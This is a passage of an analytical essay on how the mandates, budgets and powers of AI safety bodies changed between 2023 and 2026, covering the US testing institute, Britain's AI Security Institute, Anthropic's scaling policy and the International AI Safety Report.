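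NIST's announcement did not mention Mythos. The link between the two comes from reporting in The New York Times, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* summarises, and from Platformer, whose writer has a fiancé at Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety and Platformer both had some reason to like this explanation. A critic could add that Anthropic itself had advertised the model's danger. But the NSA was using the model, so officials didn't have to rely on the company's description.

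The agreements gave CAISI more of the work it already did. It had been arranging to test models since 2024, and it now had agreements with five companies instead of two, whose models had more dangerous abilities than before. The companies still took part voluntarily, and the agreements gave CAISI no right to stop a release.

New authority went to other agencies. On 2 June Trump signed an order telling the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. They would also decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered", and the NSA's director would decide when to share results with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's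 *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to two White House officials. Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's published work had helped American researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He asked the administration to let CAISI work with the NSA and to let it publish where possible. In August, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, also asked about the halt, particularly the halt in research on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

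By then CAISI had lost two directors in three months, which left it badly placed to campaign for a wider role. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and removed him after four days. Many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Khanna (2026). It then appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported his resignation on 20 July. Fall gave no public reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, and a spokesperson told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he would also continue to oversee the office.

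The U.S. Department of Commerce explains that on 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. The opening description of its job in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* changed little beyond replacing "commercial AI systems" with "commercial SI systems". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now but asks officials to propose a new one within 60 days. A broader definition could widen the institute's work even if no one there asked for it.

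On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The officials may gain influence by working closer to the president, but their institute would lose some independence.

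### The budget request and the new Force

CAISI has a small budget. Congress's agreement for the 2026 financial year again provided "up to $10,000,000", as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The Trump administration has requested, but not yet received, an extra $16 million for 2027, which would raise the total to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives slightly different figures, with an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The request also includes 34 new posts for AI work.

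The administration wanted this growth even as it proposed cutting the budget of NIST, the institute's parent agency, from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that members of Congress had added for their own districts and institutions. Quantum and biotechnology research would lose a combined $47 million. Officials at the Commerce Department and the White House fitted the agency's request to the president's priorities, so it does not show how much the institute's own staff had asked for.

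In April, a group of U.S. House members (2026) urged the committees that control spending to fully fund NIST's AI work, including CAISI. Americans for Responsible Innovation hosts the letter on its website. This is ordinary lobbying, but it lends some support to the critics' account, because it is also how a bureau gains a constituency that will defend its budget.

About $11 million of the requested increase would pay for testing American and foreign systems. Another $5 million would go to studying frontier models and publishing the results, and to "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The administration sent the request to Congress in April, but in June it stopped the institute from publishing. The promotion work is also the most openly political task proposed for the institute since Lutnick renamed it, and it reflects the politics of the tech right.

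Trump himself created the body that looks most like the critics' description. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Trump said it would keep America ahead and coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Its members include Emil Michael, who had called effective altruism dangerous. TechRadar reports that its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards, and how companies report breaches. This mandate is broad and vague, but unlike most diversity offices, the Force began with a closing date. It has 120 days to make recommendations, and its work will continue only if somebody extends it or hands the work to another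 body.

### Britain drops bias and adds crime

Britain's institute began as a taskforce, for which Rishi Sunak's government promised £100 million in April 2023. It became the AI Safety Institute that November. In a statement quoted by The Independent, Sunak said it would explore "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. The founding plan gave it the jobs of testing advanced models, doing basic safety research, and sharing information. It was not a regulator and could not block a product.

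On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, according to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

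Ministers played down the change. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the staff had "always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said that it had concentrated on security from the start. Sunak's words in 2023 and some of the institute's early work don't fit that account. In February 2024 the institute reported that image generators gave racially biased results. Experts including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, objected to the loss of this work, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

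The institute gave up its work on bias easily, which counts against the view that safety bodies never give up a subject. However, Kyle (2025) wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee that his department was still handling bias through other schemes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also wrote that he had himself instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere in the world, and had launched the criminal misuse team.

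The new team widens the mandate. Fraud is a serious crime, but it is far less severe than a man-made epidemic, and internet companies' trust and safety departments have dealt with fake images for years. Fearnley and Habli would probably call this a downward extension, towards lesser harms. The minister behind it wanted to reassure the public about crime, and his new term, "security", was about as easy to extend to fraud as "safety" had been to extend to bias.

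A better example for the critics is the institute's first report on trends in frontier AI, published in December 2025. It included a survey in which about a third of British adults said they had used AI for emotional support, companionship or conversation. People's attachment to chatbots is a reasonable subject for research, but it hardly seems one of the grave security risks that Kyle had described ten months earlier. The staff could answer that the survey continued research on effects on society that the institute had begun in 2023, under its old name, and that Kyle had promised its work "won't change".

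Britain has spent far more on its institute than the United States has on its own. Under the founding plan, the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding would continue every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. It has since run on about £66 million a year. Its technical staff grew from roughly 30 in the spring of 2024 to more than 100 the following year, as it filled posts allowed for in the original budget.

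That promise gives the institute's staff a reason not to report that the danger has passed, because the institute has to show a continuing need. They have much less to gain from reporting that the danger has doubled, because the promised sum is fixed. An official in Niskanen's model would want to escape that arrangement, and could do so by persuading ministers to add separately funded tasks. The criminal misuse team could have been such an opportunity, although Kyle announced no new money for it.

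### Anthropic's promise to pause

Safety staff inside a company can write their own mandate more directly, if executives let them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It covered catastrophes, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

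Anthropic's policy required level 3 protections against theft and misuse for any new model that tests showed could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. If those protections were not ready, the company promised to pause training more powerful models until they were. This gave safety testing more power than most diversity officers ever had, because the results could halt the company's main business.

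Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. The new version required stricter protections for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could automate AI research. It changed hacking from a possible trigger for stricter protections to a subject for further study, and extended the longest interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. In May 2025 Anthropic applied level 3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon.

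Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic would no longer commit to stopping if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It explained that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if less careful rivals carried on. The change came during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which made some readers suspect political pressure, but competition had been growing since long before the dispute.

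Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models, with outside review of some reports. This gave its safety staff more to write but less to enforce, which is close to symbolic compliance and fits poorly with the prediction that safety staff will steadily gain power. The policy's scope also stayed narrow. In two and a half years, no version added hate speech, bias or misinformation to the dangers that could trigger stricter protections.

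A written policy is weaker evidence of whether a mandate has expanded than an institute's history, because staff can gain or lose influence without any change to the text. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI gave the people who respond to alarms a stronger rule for stopping tests. Anthropic doesn't publish the size or budget of its safety teams, and there is no earlier figure to compare with Glass.ai's estimate of 119 people.

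### Thirteen risks, then eight

Concept creep would appear first in lists of harms. The best available comparison is between two editions of the International AI Safety Report. A large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio writes the report for about 30 governments. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle cited the 2025 edition's warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

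That edition grouped risks under 13 headings. Four concerned malicious use (fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons). Three concerned malfunctions (unreliable systems, bias, and loss of control). The other six concerned effects on society as a whole (jobs, the gap between countries in AI research, the concentration of the market in a few companies, the environment, privacy, and copyright).

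The February 2026 edition had eight, and dropped the headings for bias, the research gap, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. It narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. The removed subjects were mostly ones that critics on the right had complained about, along with several that mattered to the left.

The one new heading, "Risks to human autonomy", covers the possibility that people who rely on AI will think less critically or become attached to chatbot companions. Two other headings grew wider. Fake content became "AI-generated content and criminal activity", and the manipulation of public opinion became "influence and manipulation", which also covers manipulating one person in a private conversation. These changes show some concept creep in Haslam's sense, since each takes in milder or different cases,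 but the list as a whole became much shorter.

In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people narrowed a category when clear examples of it became common, which may help to explain the shorter list. Models became much better at hacking and biology between the two editions, so the writers had plenty of serious dangers to include. If this theory is right, the list would grow again if those dangers came under control. Comparing the two editions can't confirm that, and the list could also be shorter because the writers wanted to keep the second edition short.

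It is also unclear how freely the report's writers chose to drop bias from the list. The British institute provides the report's secretariat, and the minister responsible for the institute had removed bias from its work a year earlier. No evidence shows that he influenced the report. But the two changes may both reflect the political mood of 2025, when many governments wanted to hear less about social harms and more about security.

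### The four cases together

The table leaves out work that grew only because models became more capable or more companies agreed to testing.

| Case | Added | Dropped | Who decided | Power over developers | Budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute, 2023–2026 | Foreign models; opposing foreign regulation | Privacy; workforce skills | The president and the commerce secretary | Voluntary testing throughout; told to stop publishing in 2026 | Up to $10 million a year; $27–28 million and 34 AI posts requested for 2027 |
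| UK institute, 2023–2025 | Fraud and other crime; emotional use of chatbots | Bias | The technology secretary, except for the chatbot research | Voluntary testing throughout | About £66 million a year; technical staff up from about 30 to over 100 |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023–2026 | Roadmap and risk reports | General promise to pause | The company's leaders | Weaker | Unpublished; one outside estimate of 119 safety staff |
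| International AI Safety Report, 2025–2026 | Human autonomy; wider headings on crime and manipulation | Bias, privacy, copyright and three others | The authors, working for governments | None | Around 100 contributors to each edition |

The British research on emotional support is the clearest candidate for an expansion that staff chose. Politicians made nearly all the other changes to the two institutes, expanding them in some ways and cutting them back in others. Neither institute gained the power to block a model.

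Four cases can't establish how safety bodies usually behave. If a researcher counted the British institute as having expanded itself and the other three cases as not having done so, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of safety bodies that expand themselves would run from less than 1% to about 81%, even if the four were a random sample.

These cases aren't a random sample either. They are prominent and produce public documents, which makes them easy to study and easy for politicians to interfere with. A less visible body might expand without anyone noticing. METR, which no minister controls, has raised money much faster than the American institute, and the auditors that some state laws would create have hardly begun work. The cases also influence one another, since the British institute supports the international report and tests Anthropic's models.

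The institutes' short history also limits the comparison. Kalev and colleagues followed diversity programmes for 31 years, while neither institute had existed for more than about three years by the end of 2026. Both spent most of that time under governments that wanted to appear friendly to the AI industry. An institute with a secure budget, a permanent director and ministers who had stopped paying attention would be a harder test of the critics' theory, but no such institute has existed yet.
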